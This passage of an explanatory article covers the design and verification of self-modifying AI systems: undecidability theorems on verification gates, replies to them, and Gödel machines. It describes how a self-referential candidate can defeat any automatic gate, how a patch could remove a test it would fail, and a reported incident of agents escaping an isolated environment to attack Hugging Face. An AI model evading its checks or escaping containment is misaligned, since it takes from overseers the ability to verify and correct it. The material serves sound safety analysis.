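# How hard it is to design and verify systems that modify their own architecture

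## What it means to modify one's own architecture and to verify the result

A self-modifying AI system can change its own code, structure or the numbers it has learned, or can build the system that will replace it. Programs that alter their own code are old and mostly unremarkable. Yampolskiy (2015) notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that virus writers use self-modifying code to evade detection software and other programmers use it to hinder reverse engineering, but neither group changes the underlying algorithm. Self-modification becomes a safety question when the changes alter what a system can do or how it decides, and when the altered system goes on to make further changes. The designers then have to build the first version so that later versions still behave as intended, and someone has to verify that they do.

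The idea that such changes could build on one another comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than they can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Around 2000 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a first system, possibly a modest one, designed to understand and rewrite itself. The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning repeated self-modification in which each version helps to produce a better next version. It does not necessarily lead to an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, as Yampolskiy recounts it, assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system,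 and this assumption can fail. In Yampolskiy's illustration, a program that speeds up other programs and is applied to itself might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second and, a few passes later, nothing.

### Five depths of change

Most current AI agents have two main parts. One is a large language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The other is the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the agent at time $t$ as

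$$A_t=(\theta_t,\Sigma_t),\qquad \Sigma_t=(p_t,m_t,\mathcal{T}_t,g_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights and $\Sigma_t$ for the scaffold, which consists of prompts $p_t$, memory $m_t$, tools $\mathcal{T}_t$ and control logic $g_t$. The agent modifies itself when something it did or produced leads to a lasting change in $\theta$ or $\Sigma$. Notes that it keeps during one task and then discards do not count.

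Suppose an agent manages a company's file store. One part of its scaffold, the planning module, turns a request into an ordered list of steps, and another part carries them out. The agent keeps planning near-identical requests from scratch, so it proposes a patch to its own planning module that would store finished plans and reuse them.

The shallowest alternative to that patch would be to train the model further on records of the agent's own successful plans. This would change only the weights and leave the scaffold, the network's layout and the training procedure fixed. Since "architecture" means a system's structure and excludes the values it has learned, this is the only depth at which a system modifies itself without modifying its architecture. Even a change this shallow can affect tasks unrelated to planning, and there is no changed line of code to inspect.

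The patch changes the scaffold and leaves the weights as they were. Ren and colleagues describe such changes as faster and easier to reverse than retraining. These changes can still have far-reaching effects, because the scaffold determines which actions the agent can take. For example, an agent with no tool for deleting files cannot learn to delete them by practice, but a patch can add the tool.

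At the next level, a system modifies its learning algorithm, the rule that turns experience into new weights. Ren and colleagues trace work at this level to Yoshua Bengio and co-workers, who showed in 1991 that such a rule can have its own adjustable parameters, and to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1993 described a network that learns to modify some of its own weights. The network's layout stays fixed, as does the outer measure used to judge which rule learns better. An engineer can see what a new rule does only after the system has done some learning with it.

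Changing the layout of the network, meaning its layers and the connections between them, goes deeper still. In neural architecture search, which Barret Zoph and Quoc Le applied to neural networks in 2017, a controller program proposes layouts and improves its proposals based on how well the resulting networks perform. The controller, the set of available parts and the scoring method stay fixed. The old weights usually do not carry over to a new layout, because the connections they belonged to may no longer exist.

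The deepest kind of modification is designing a successor. The file-store agent might design and train a replacement that has no separate planning module, so no part of the machinery has to stay fixed. Yampolskiy asks what "self" could mean for a system that has replaced most of its own source code, and suggests treating it as a system that builds a different one, better at achieving the same goals. On that reading, only the goals stay constant, and only if somebody can check the successor against them.

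Depth measures how much of the system a change leaves intact, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is, because even a one-line edit to the scaffold can remove a permission check.

### Specifications and gates

The company has a rule that no file may disappear from its file store unless a person has agreed. An engineer turns the rule into a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. It requires that, in every plan, each deletion come after a step in which a person gives approval.

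Verification means showing that the patched planner meets this specification, either by proof or by evidence whose strength the checker can state. A proof would cover every possible request. Testing, which is more common, means running the planner on a sample of requests and looking for violations. It takes less work than a proof but provides less assurance. A planner that breaks the rule at random on one request in a thousand still has a 37% chance of passing all of a thousand tests.

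Suppose the engineer finds a proof and the patch is installed. In March a person approved the deletion of some old drafts, and the planner stored that plan, including the approval. In April a similar request arrives. The planner reuses the plan with the approval already marked as given, and the agent deletes a different set of drafts that nobody meant to lose. Each deletion did come after an approval, so the proof was correct, but the specification was wrong. Checking that the specification is the right one is called validation. A proof cannot do this, because the specification has to be compared with what people wanted, which they had not written down.

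The repair is easy enough for a planner, since the rule can state that the approval must name the files and belong to the current request. It is much less clear what to write for a general-purpose system. Yampolskiy observes that a gain in one domain may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to say whether a new version is an improvement. Designers then tend to settle for a proxy score, a measurable number that stands in for what they want.

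Whatever the method of checking, a procedure called the gate uses the result to accept or reject the proposed modification. A gate is sound if it never accepts a bad modification and complete if it never rejects a good one, where "good" means good by the specification. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. No automatic gate can have both for every program that a system might propose, because of a basic limit on computation known as undecidability, so designers who insist on soundness must accept that the gate will reject some good modifications.

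In some early systems, a person often decided which changes to keep. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980, rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues, following Schmidhuber, attribute much of its practical success to the user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules.

### Why a changing system is harder to check than a fixed one

The company could spend a year on a proof about its planner and rely on that proof as long as the planner didn't change. Once the agent patches the planner, the proof describes a program that is no longer running. Parts of the proof may still hold, but someone has to work out which parts after every patch.

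The checker may change as well. If the gate is a set of tests in the same code repository, a patch that speeds up planning can also remove a test that the new planner would fail. A subtler problem arises when the author and reviewer are versions of the same model. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, and Anthropic found that this reviewer would have flagged about one in three of the bugs that had caused earlier incidents on its claude.ai service. The reviewer is worth having as an extra filter, since those bugs had slipped past the checks of the time, but a gate that misses two-thirds of a set of known, serious bugs is far from sound. Anthropic also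 presents the catches as mistakes that its engineers had missed in their own code, so the figure is weak evidence of how well Claude spots the errors that Claude tends to make.

One defence is a trusted core, a part of the system that modifications may not change and that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For the file-store agent, the core would hold the specification, the gate, and the permission system that keeps the agent from editing either. Eric Nivel and colleagues, whom Yampolskiy cites, use the phrase "bounded autonomy" for systems with elements that self-modification cannot change. The drawback is that the core does not improve, and any mistake in it remains in every later version. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, has no protected part and may rewrite even its own theorem prover.

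Then there are the versions that do not exist yet. Nobody can test them, so any guarantee about them has to run through the gate. Designers choose an invariant, a property that every permitted modification must preserve, and reason by induction. Write $I(v)$ for "version $v$ has the property". If $I(v_0)$ holds for the first version, and if for every $n$

$$I(v_n)\ \text{ and the gate accepts } v_{n+1}\ \Longrightarrow\ I(v_{n+1}),$$

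then every version in the chain has the property, however long the chain grows.

If the invariant $I$ requires only that the system get approval before deleting, a patch could satisfy it and still let later patches skip the check. The guarantee would then no longer hold for later versions. $I$ must therefore also require the next version to submit its own changes to the same check. This makes $I$ partly a property of the system's own checking, and much of the formal difficulty starts from this self-reference.

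### Which depths are real in late 2026

Changes to weights and scaffolds are established practice. Ren and colleagues survey a large literature in which agents generate the data for their own further training, or edit their own prompts, memory and tools, and some experimental agents rewrite the whole scaffold. When AI systems at the leading companies help design learning algorithms, network layouts and successors, they work alongside people. Yampolskiy calls recursive self-improvement direct if the system itself is responsible for all modifications, and indirect if humans remain part of the loop. By this definition, Anthropic and OpenAI reported indirect self-improvement in 2026.

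Anthropic uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June that it had not reached that point. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity.

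The results are strongest where people set the goal in advance. Anthropic tests each Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In a more open experiment, Claude-powered agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. However, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

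It is less clear how well models judge what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had a Claude model judge whether the researcher or another Claude model proposed the better next step. The April 2026 model won 64% of these comparisons, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic had selected these moments because the researcher made a mistake. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

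In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, OpenAI describes a similar division of labour, in which an automated "research intern" carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, while people set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that in November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

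The closest outside assessment of the total effect of such help is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot follow much of the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the central finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica adds that the estimated speedup drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence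 comes from tasks with clear answers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of the pace of overall progress would imply a much larger change in daily research work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through better methods and more computing power for training. If growth in training compute has not sped up, better methods must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes research labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $C$, and if the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to $\sqrt{LC}$. With $C$ on its old path, effective labour has to rise by a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra guesses that the current factor is about 10, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, but calls this figure very uncertain.

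The model counts checking together with all other research labour, so it cannot show whether checking has kept pace. Anthropic's experience suggests that it has not, because human code review became a bottleneck as engineers submitted more code. People at Anthropic still decide which changes go into the next AI model, but they now receive far more changes, and the system that wrote most of them also does part of the reviewing.

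## Why no automatic check can judge every self-modification

The claim that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete rests on two results. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, extends this to properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure that always finishes can tell correctly, for every program, whether that program has it.

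An automatic checker can tell whether a program is shorter than a thousand lines by counting the lines in its text, but no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file without approval, because that depends on what the program does when it runs.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file without approval. For any program X, we could write a new program that runs X in isolation and, once X stops, deletes a file without approval. The new program deletes the file exactly when X stops, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program stops. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every program.

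*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists, so the program is safe exactly if the conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. Tests of up to a million steps reveal no violation. For prohibitions like this one, watching the program will eventually expose any violation, but no method can clear every safe program. Duties are even harder to check. If every request must eventually get an answer, no method can confirm every violation either, because a request that has waited a long time may still be answered.

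### A candidate that does the opposite of the verdict

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply this to systems that propose changes to themselves. An agent, with all its code and weights, is a finite string of symbols, so it can be treated as a program and given a number. Let $p$ be the current agent and $q$ a proposed replacement, and write $\varphi_p(x)$ for the output of $p$ on input $x$, if it ever produces one. The true score $J(p)$ stands for what the designers care about, and there may be no way to compute it. The gate $V(p,q)$ must always finish, and returns 1 to install $q$ or 0 to keep $p$. It is sound if

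$$V(p,q)=1\ \Longrightarrow\ J(q)>J(p),$$

and complete if the implication also runs the other way. "Good" here means strictly better than the current agent, which asks more than compliance with a rule.

Their Theorem 1 states that no gate is both, even for a score as simple as this one: $J(p)=1$ if $p$, given the input 0, stops and outputs 1, and $J(p)=0$ otherwise. To prove it, suppose that such a gate $V$ exists, and let the current agent $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so that $J(p)=0$. Now consider a candidate $q$ with

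$$\varphi_q(0)=1-V(p,q).$$

The candidate $q$ contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the proposal to replace $p$ with $q$. The gate always gives a verdict, and $q$ then produces the output that makes that verdict wrong. If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than $p$, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate is not complete.

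The program $q$ has to feed its own text to the gate, and it is not obvious that a program can obtain its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result of computability theory, guarantees that it can. The same theorem explains why some programs can print their own source code.

In the file-store example, the patch to the planner would include a copy of the company's gate. When the first request arrived, the new planner would run the gate on itself and skip the approval step only if the gate let it through.

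A better definition of the score does not help. The proof works for any $J$ that depends only on behaviour and has at least two values that can be ranked, because $q$ can imitate a low-scoring agent when accepted and a high-scoring one when rejected. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but their proof adds an explicit recipe for the candidate that defeats a given gate. They see this as the formal counterpart of a practical problem in which a proposer learns what the reviewer approves of and optimises for that. They have also formalised their three main theorems in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof, so anyone who disputes the conclusion has to question what the theorems apply to.

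### Searching, flipping coins and keeping secrets

Theorem 2 also rules out a less demanding procedure, one that searches the agent's proposals and returns one improvement if there is any. This would be enough for a company, which doesn't need a verdict on every conceivable patch. The theorem holds even when the procedure can read the code of the program that generates the proposals.

The construction puts the self-reference in the generator. Its first proposal, $q$, runs the searcher on this same generator. If the searcher picks $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the searcher picks anything else, or nothing, then $q$ outputs 1 and the searcher has missed the only improvement on the list, since all the other proposals are copies of the current agent. Rice's theorem alone does not give this result, because it concerns classifying all programs rather than finding one good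 one.

A real gate may also differ from $V$ by giving different answers on different runs, as a reviewer based on a language model can. Suppose that a gate uses random coin flips, always finishes, and is wrong at most a third of the time on any given pair of agents. Because it always finishes, there are finitely many possible sequences of flips for each pair. An ordinary program could go through them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least one half. That program would be sound and complete without randomness, which is impossible by Theorem 1, so no such gate can exist.

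A secret gate can still be defeated. Secrecy makes the proposer's work harder, since it can no longer copy the gate's code into a candidate, but a candidate that defeats the gate exists whether or not anyone can write it down, so the guarantee is still false. Every acceptance or rejection also gives the proposer some information about the gate, so secrecy weakens over time. A gate that stores earlier proposals and changes its behaviour can also be defeated. At any given moment, whatever its memory contains, it is an ordinary gate, and Theorem 1 gives a candidate that defeats it.

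A gate that consults a person is not a computable procedure in the sense of the theorems, and Moser and colleagues treat this case as open. But human reviewers may still face the same limits. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) describes the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that no physical process can compute anything that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) cannot. If the thesis is right, it applies to reviewers' brains too, and a candidate that could simulate the reviewer could use the same trick, though nobody can build such a candidate. People also have no known ability to solve undecidable problems. The best reason to have a person at the gate is that people know what they wanted and can notice when the specification has missed it.

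### What a time limit buys

Designers can recover the guarantees by limiting running time and the number of proposals. Let $J_T(p)=1$ if $p$ outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the searcher considers at most $B$ proposals and has a fixed number of steps to generate each. Theorem 3 shows that brute force then works. The searcher runs the current agent for $T$ steps, then runs each proposal for $T$ steps, and returns the first one with a higher score. It always finishes, never returns a proposal that fails to raise $J_T$, and finds one that raises it if any of the $B$ proposals does.

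The self-referential candidate now fails. It needs the searcher's verdict on itself before it can answer, but the searcher reaches that verdict by running the candidate for up to $T$ steps. The candidate must therefore wait for a simulation of itself that lasts until the time limit, which leaves it no time to answer. Its score is 0, so the searcher is right to pass it over. The limits can differ between proposals, as long as the searcher can compute them in advance.

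This recovery takes a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about the first $T$ steps must spend nearly $T$ steps on some programs, so there is no general shortcut to running the program. That is acceptable for a planner that answers within a second, but much less so for an agent that will manage a file store for years. The computation grows steeply when the agent interacts with its surroundings. Moser and colleagues extend Theorem 3 to that case by summing over every possible history, assuming finitely many actions and observations and exact knowledge of the environment's probabilities. With ten possible observations at each of 50 steps, there are $10^{50}$ histories. The guarantee also covers only $J_T$, so every accepted update in a series can raise the measured score while the true score falls.

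### From "no universal gate" to "no verification"

Some authors draw a much stronger conclusion from these theorems. In 2016 Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argued that a superintelligent system would include every program a computer can run, so that strictly containing it would require simulating all of them, which is impossible. The fullest recent version comes from Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, and deals directly with self-modification. It runs roughly as follows:

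1. A generally intelligent system can run any program, and can rewrite itself without restriction.
2. Safety is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide it for such systems.
3. Finite hardware does not help. Checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle but can take an infeasible amount of computation. By a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, no algorithm can decide whether a property holds across all finite configurations.
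4. A certificate for the present version does not carry over to the next, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a modification preserves safety.
5. A second AI cannot fill the gap. To audit a general system it would have to be just as general, and then it would need an auditor of its own.
6. Tests and time-limited inspections see only a finite part of the system's behaviour, and the system can misbehave everywhere else.

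Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can have a lasting safety certificate only if its behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

The fourth step is the one specific to self-modification. Let $\Phi$ be the operation that turns the program of one version into the program of the next, and let $P$ be the set of safe behaviours. The question is for which programs $x$ the safety status survives the change:

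$$\{x : \varphi_x\in P \iff \varphi_{\Phi(x)}\in P\}.$$

If $\Phi$ treats programs with the same behaviour alike, then whether a program survives the change depends only on its behaviour. If $\Phi$ also turns some safe program into an unsafe one, and a further technical condition holds, some programs survive and others don't. Rice's theorem then applies again, so no algorithm can decide which programs belong to the set.

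Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. It starts from the fact that a proof is only as trustworthy as whatever checked it. The checker may contain errors, so something has to check the checker, and so on without end. More checking lowers the probability of error but never to zero. Yampolskiy infers that AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe", and adds that more capable systems are less likely to be predictable or controllable.

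This regress applies equally to every mathematical theorem and every program that controls a train, so it can't explain why AI would be harder to verify than other software. It does show that verification gives high confidence but not certainty. Yampolskiy agrees, writing that repeated checking should provide as much assurance "as we are willing to pay for" and that the paper's own argument is only probably correct.

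### Arbitrary programs and chosen ones

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, is the most direct reply to the argument from Rice's theorem. It points out that the theorem rules out a procedure for deciding about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Designers can also build a capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs. CSER adds that a system may be predictable in principle but too complicated to predict in practice. Fox goes further, arguing that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. But the two-line reduction to Turing's result still works for a plain rule about behaviour,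 such as the one on deleting files, so CSER's distinction is the more useful reply.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed system can be verified, and bases the argument on what happens when the system changes. But the theorem about modifications assumes an operation $\Phi$ that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. If $\Phi$ includes a sound gate that later changes cannot alter, the gate prevents this and the assumption fails. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that a designer can avoid the theorem by restricting $\Phi$ to a small set of permitted transformations, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement.

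A system can have a lasting certificate even if it never stops changing. Take a program whose $n$-th version answers every request with the number $n$, never touches a file, and then replaces itself with version $n+1$. Its behaviour never settles down, yet a one-line induction shows that every version is safe. This program isn't intelligent, but if intelligent systems are impossible to certify, the reason must be something other than constant change.

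The steps about supervisors and tests are both weak because they overlook proofs. Gumbau Mezquita models practical checking as observing what a system does on a finite set of inputs, but a proof works from the program's text and can cover infinitely many inputs at once. The program that checks the proof can be small and fixed, however complex the system is and whoever found the proof, because it only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. A checker therefore doesn't need to be as general as the system it checks.

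The remaining claim is that general intelligence requires the freedom to run anything. Current agents do write and run their own code, so a designer cannot always answer, as CSER does, that the system will be built differently. But designers can still prove things about a system's outputs. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that passes each output of a model to a judge, a program that either approves it or replaces it with a harmless default. If the model and the judge always finish, every output that leaves the system has the judge's approval, and this can be proved without understanding the model. Safety then depends entirely on how well the judge detects harm in a single output. It can easily detect a plan to delete files without approval, but it may miss a sequence of harmless-looking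 steps that together cause damage.

Melo and colleagues recommend building safety into the architecture. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that all its outputs satisfy the judge. But a designer can start from components with proved properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, which produces an unlimited number of systems with the same guarantee. They also want every system to have a built-in stopping point. A neural network that performs a fixed number of operations always stops, but an agent that calls it in a loop may not, so they add a counter that ends the loop.

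The title of Melo and colleagues' paper overstates what stopping achieves. A program that takes an even number greater than 2 and reports whether it is the sum of two primes stops on every input, but deciding whether it will ever answer "no" would settle Goldbach's conjecture. The question becomes decidable if the program always stops and the length of its inputs is also limited, which is the case Melo and colleagues work through. Inputs of $L$ bits leave $2^L$ cases to check, which they acknowledge is intractable for any realistic $L$. They also say that being able to decide whether a system is aligned does not make it aligned.

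Programmers have worked under restrictions of this kind for decades. The survey *Software is infrastructure* (2025) notes that the proof assistant Rocq accepts a recursive definition only if its form guarantees that it will halt, and that the halting problem is decidable for some languages expressive enough for writing device drivers. Type systems, which reject programs that combine data in nonsensical ways, are mostly sound and incomplete, so they also reject some programs that would have run correctly, which programmers then rewrite.

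In a small enough setting, we can state exactly how much a restriction on edits limits an agent. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) describes an agent that repairs programs that combine eight yes-or-no inputs through a fixed tree of seven nodes, each of which performs one of three logical operations. The checker can compare a repair with its target on all 256 possible inputs, so it is sound and complete. There are 2,187 such programs, but only 81 remain available if the agent may edit only the four nodes nearest the inputs. Lu proves that the agent then cannot reach one simple target, "the first four inputs are all true, or the last four are", however well it searches.

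### Worst cases and one-sided gates

The theorems are also about worst cases. They establish that some candidate defeats each gate, but not how often one turns up. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *design implement and verify* makes a similar point with a program that nobody who wanted an adder would write, because it adds two numbers correctly only if some unrelated computation never stops.

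That is reassuring about accidents, but less so about a capable system that benefits from getting its proposals accepted, because such a system does not choose programs at random. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment that it had tested and validated. The agents escaped by chaining together previously unknown vulnerabilities, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident did not involve self-reference or undecidability, but it suggests that a gate's rare failures matter more when a system is searching for them.

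Better searches for flaws help defenders only up to a point. If a checker finds a violation, the program is unsafe. But Kang and Kim prove that a checker that searches within a computable budget and declares a program safe when it finds no violation will be wrong about infinitely many unsafe programs, however good its guesses are.

Designers can avoid relying on silence by giving up completeness. If a gate installs a change only when it comes with a proof that the change is good, and checks that proof in a sound proof system, it never accepts a bad modification, but it must miss infinitely many good ones. If the self-referential candidate would misbehave once accepted, there is no valid proof that it is good, so the gate rejects it and the system misses one improvement. This trade suits self-modification because the current version keeps running when a proposal is rejected.

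Pérez-Acle describes a less demanding target for such a gate. The gate needs a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, and it may admit or refuse anything in between. For the file store, the company might require the gate to admit any patch that only reorders steps and leaves each approval attached to its deletion. The gate would have to refuse any patch that can delete without approval. A more ambitious patch that is safe, but that nobody can prove safe, falls in between, so the gate may refuse it. How many useful changes are lost this way depends on how many have proofs that someone can find, which the undecidability theorems do not establish.

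## Machines that change only when they can prove the change is better

The Gödel machine is the best-known design for a system that accepts no change to itself without proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for rewrites, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, but the design is precise enough to show what a guarantee about self-modification has to assume.

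### From axioms to a rewrite

A Gödel machine runs for $T$ time steps on hardware that its designers can describe exactly. Its goal is to maximise a utility function $u$, typically the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its run:

$$u(s,Env)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s,Env\Big].$$

Here $s$ is the content of the machine's memory, $Env$ is the state of its surroundings, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution that governs how the surroundings respond. The designers have to specify a set of distributions that contains $\mu$, but they don't need to know which one it is.

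The initial program $p$ has two parts, which run in parallel. The solver deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for ways to improve the whole program, including itself.

The searcher derives theorems from axioms that the designers write into $p$. Hardware axioms specify how each instruction changes the memory, and environment axioms restrict how the surroundings can react to what the machine does. Reward axioms assign a value to certain inputs and a penalty to computation, and utility axioms combine these into $u$. The designers also include ordinary arithmetic and probability theory. Other axioms record the initial contents of the memory, which include $p$. The program therefore contains a description of itself, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible.

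The searcher looks for proofs by running many small programs called proof techniques, each of which writes a proof line by line. A technique can add only an axiom, a valid inference, or an observation of the machine's own memory, so it cannot produce an invalid proof. It cannot observe memory that would change while the machine was reading it.

A technique can also write a candidate rewrite, called *switchprog*. A single bit, *switchbit*, determines whether the machine runs it. The searcher's task is to prove, for some time $t_1$ in the near future, the target theorem

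$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}=1),Env(t_1)\big]>u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}=0),Env(t_1)\big].$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "the same memory, but with this bit set as shown". The left side is the expected utility of handing control to *switchprog* at $t_1$, and the right side is the expected utility of continuing to run $p$, which would keep searching for other rewrites. When the searcher has a proof, a checking routine confirms that there is still time before $t_1$, sets the bit, waits until $t_1$, and starts *switchprog*. *Switchprog* may then overwrite everything except a few hardware-reserved items, such as the clock.

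Schmidhuber calls every rewrite accepted in this way globally optimal because the right side of the inequality already includes any better rewrites $p$ would have found later, along with what would be lost by waiting for them. If waiting were the better choice, the theorem would be false, and a consistent set of true axioms could not prove it. But this optimality is relative to $p$'s search. An excellent program that $p$ would never have found adds nothing to the right side, so an accepted rewrite can still be far worse than the best program that exists.

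### Pressing a lever

Schmidhuber sketches a case in which the proof is short. The solver is a very general method that receives no reward during its long preparation phase, and its environment contains a lever that gives a reward with each press.

Suppose the machine runs for a million steps, the preparation lasts until step 900,000, and the axioms specify that each press takes one step and earns 1, with no way to earn more in a step. The searcher finds a *switchprog* that abandons the preparation and presses the lever from then on. If the machine switches at step 10,000, it has 990,000 steps left. If installing the new program takes 10 of those steps, switching earns 989,990.

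The value of carrying on is harder to calculate, because it depends on what the searcher would find next, but the proof needs only an upper bound. The machine earns nothing until the preparation ends or another rewrite takes over. If finding and checking another rewrite takes at least 100 steps, carrying on earns at most 989,900. That is less than 989,990, so the target theorem holds and the machine switches. Schmidhuber makes the same point about speeding up part of the proof searcher, where a proof has to show only which option is better, not the exact value of either.

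The new program does not need a proof searcher. Schmidhuber accepts this, noting that the machine may delete most of its software, including the searcher, when endlessly repeating a simple action earns the most. If the lever jams at step 20,000, which the axioms had ruled out, the machine keeps pressing it and has no software left that could find another rewrite. The machine keeps its proof requirement through a rewrite only when it calculates that keeping the requirement is worth more than removing it.

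### What the guarantee rests on

The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world, as the jammed lever shows. Schmidhuber argues that designers can formalise any assumption about the environment, since otherwise scientists could not write papers about it. But formalising an assumption doesn't make it true. The axioms for the agent that manages a company's file store would have to cover what employees will ask for and which files they will later miss. Axioms that allow for a wider range of environments are more likely to cover the real one, but they also make it harder to prove that a rewrite is better. Even the hardware axioms are idealised, because real hardware makes errors. Schmidhuber suggests a version in which theorems hold only with a stated probability, and considers it perhaps the most realistic.

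The utility function has to be right from the start. A Gödel machine can change it only if the change is an improvement according to the old function, so it can't switch to a "bogus" one just because that would give large rewards. This rule protects the original function whether it is good or bad. If the company rewards its agent for completing requests and forgets to penalise lost files, the agent may be able to prove that skipping approvals is an improvement.

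The same mechanism is supposed to keep later rewrites safe. The left side of the target theorem counts everything that happens after the switch, including further rewrites, so one proof covers the whole chain. But to find such a proof, the machine has to reason about changes its successor will make based on the successor's own proofs, and Löb's theorem limits how far the machine can trust those proofs.

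Useful proofs must also be short enough to find. The searcher gives each proof technique $w$ a share $P(w)$ of the search time. If $w$ alone would need $f$ steps to write the proof, the whole search takes at most about $f/P(w)$ steps. Schmidhuber calls this an optimal order of complexity because $P(w)$ does not depend on how hard the proof is, but $P(w)$ can be tiny. If techniques consist of instructions from a set of 50, and shorter techniques get larger shares in the usual way, a technique of 20 instructions has a share of $50^{-20}$. The search could then take about $10^{34}$ times as long as running that technique alone. A Gödel machine could in principle speed up its own searcher, but it has to find the proof for that rewrite first.

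AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of major theorems. This makes much weaker an objection that was common when Schmidhuber wrote, that automated provers could not handle nontrivial theorems without human help. But even a better prover still needs to be given true axioms about a company and its employees.

### Improvements that have no proof

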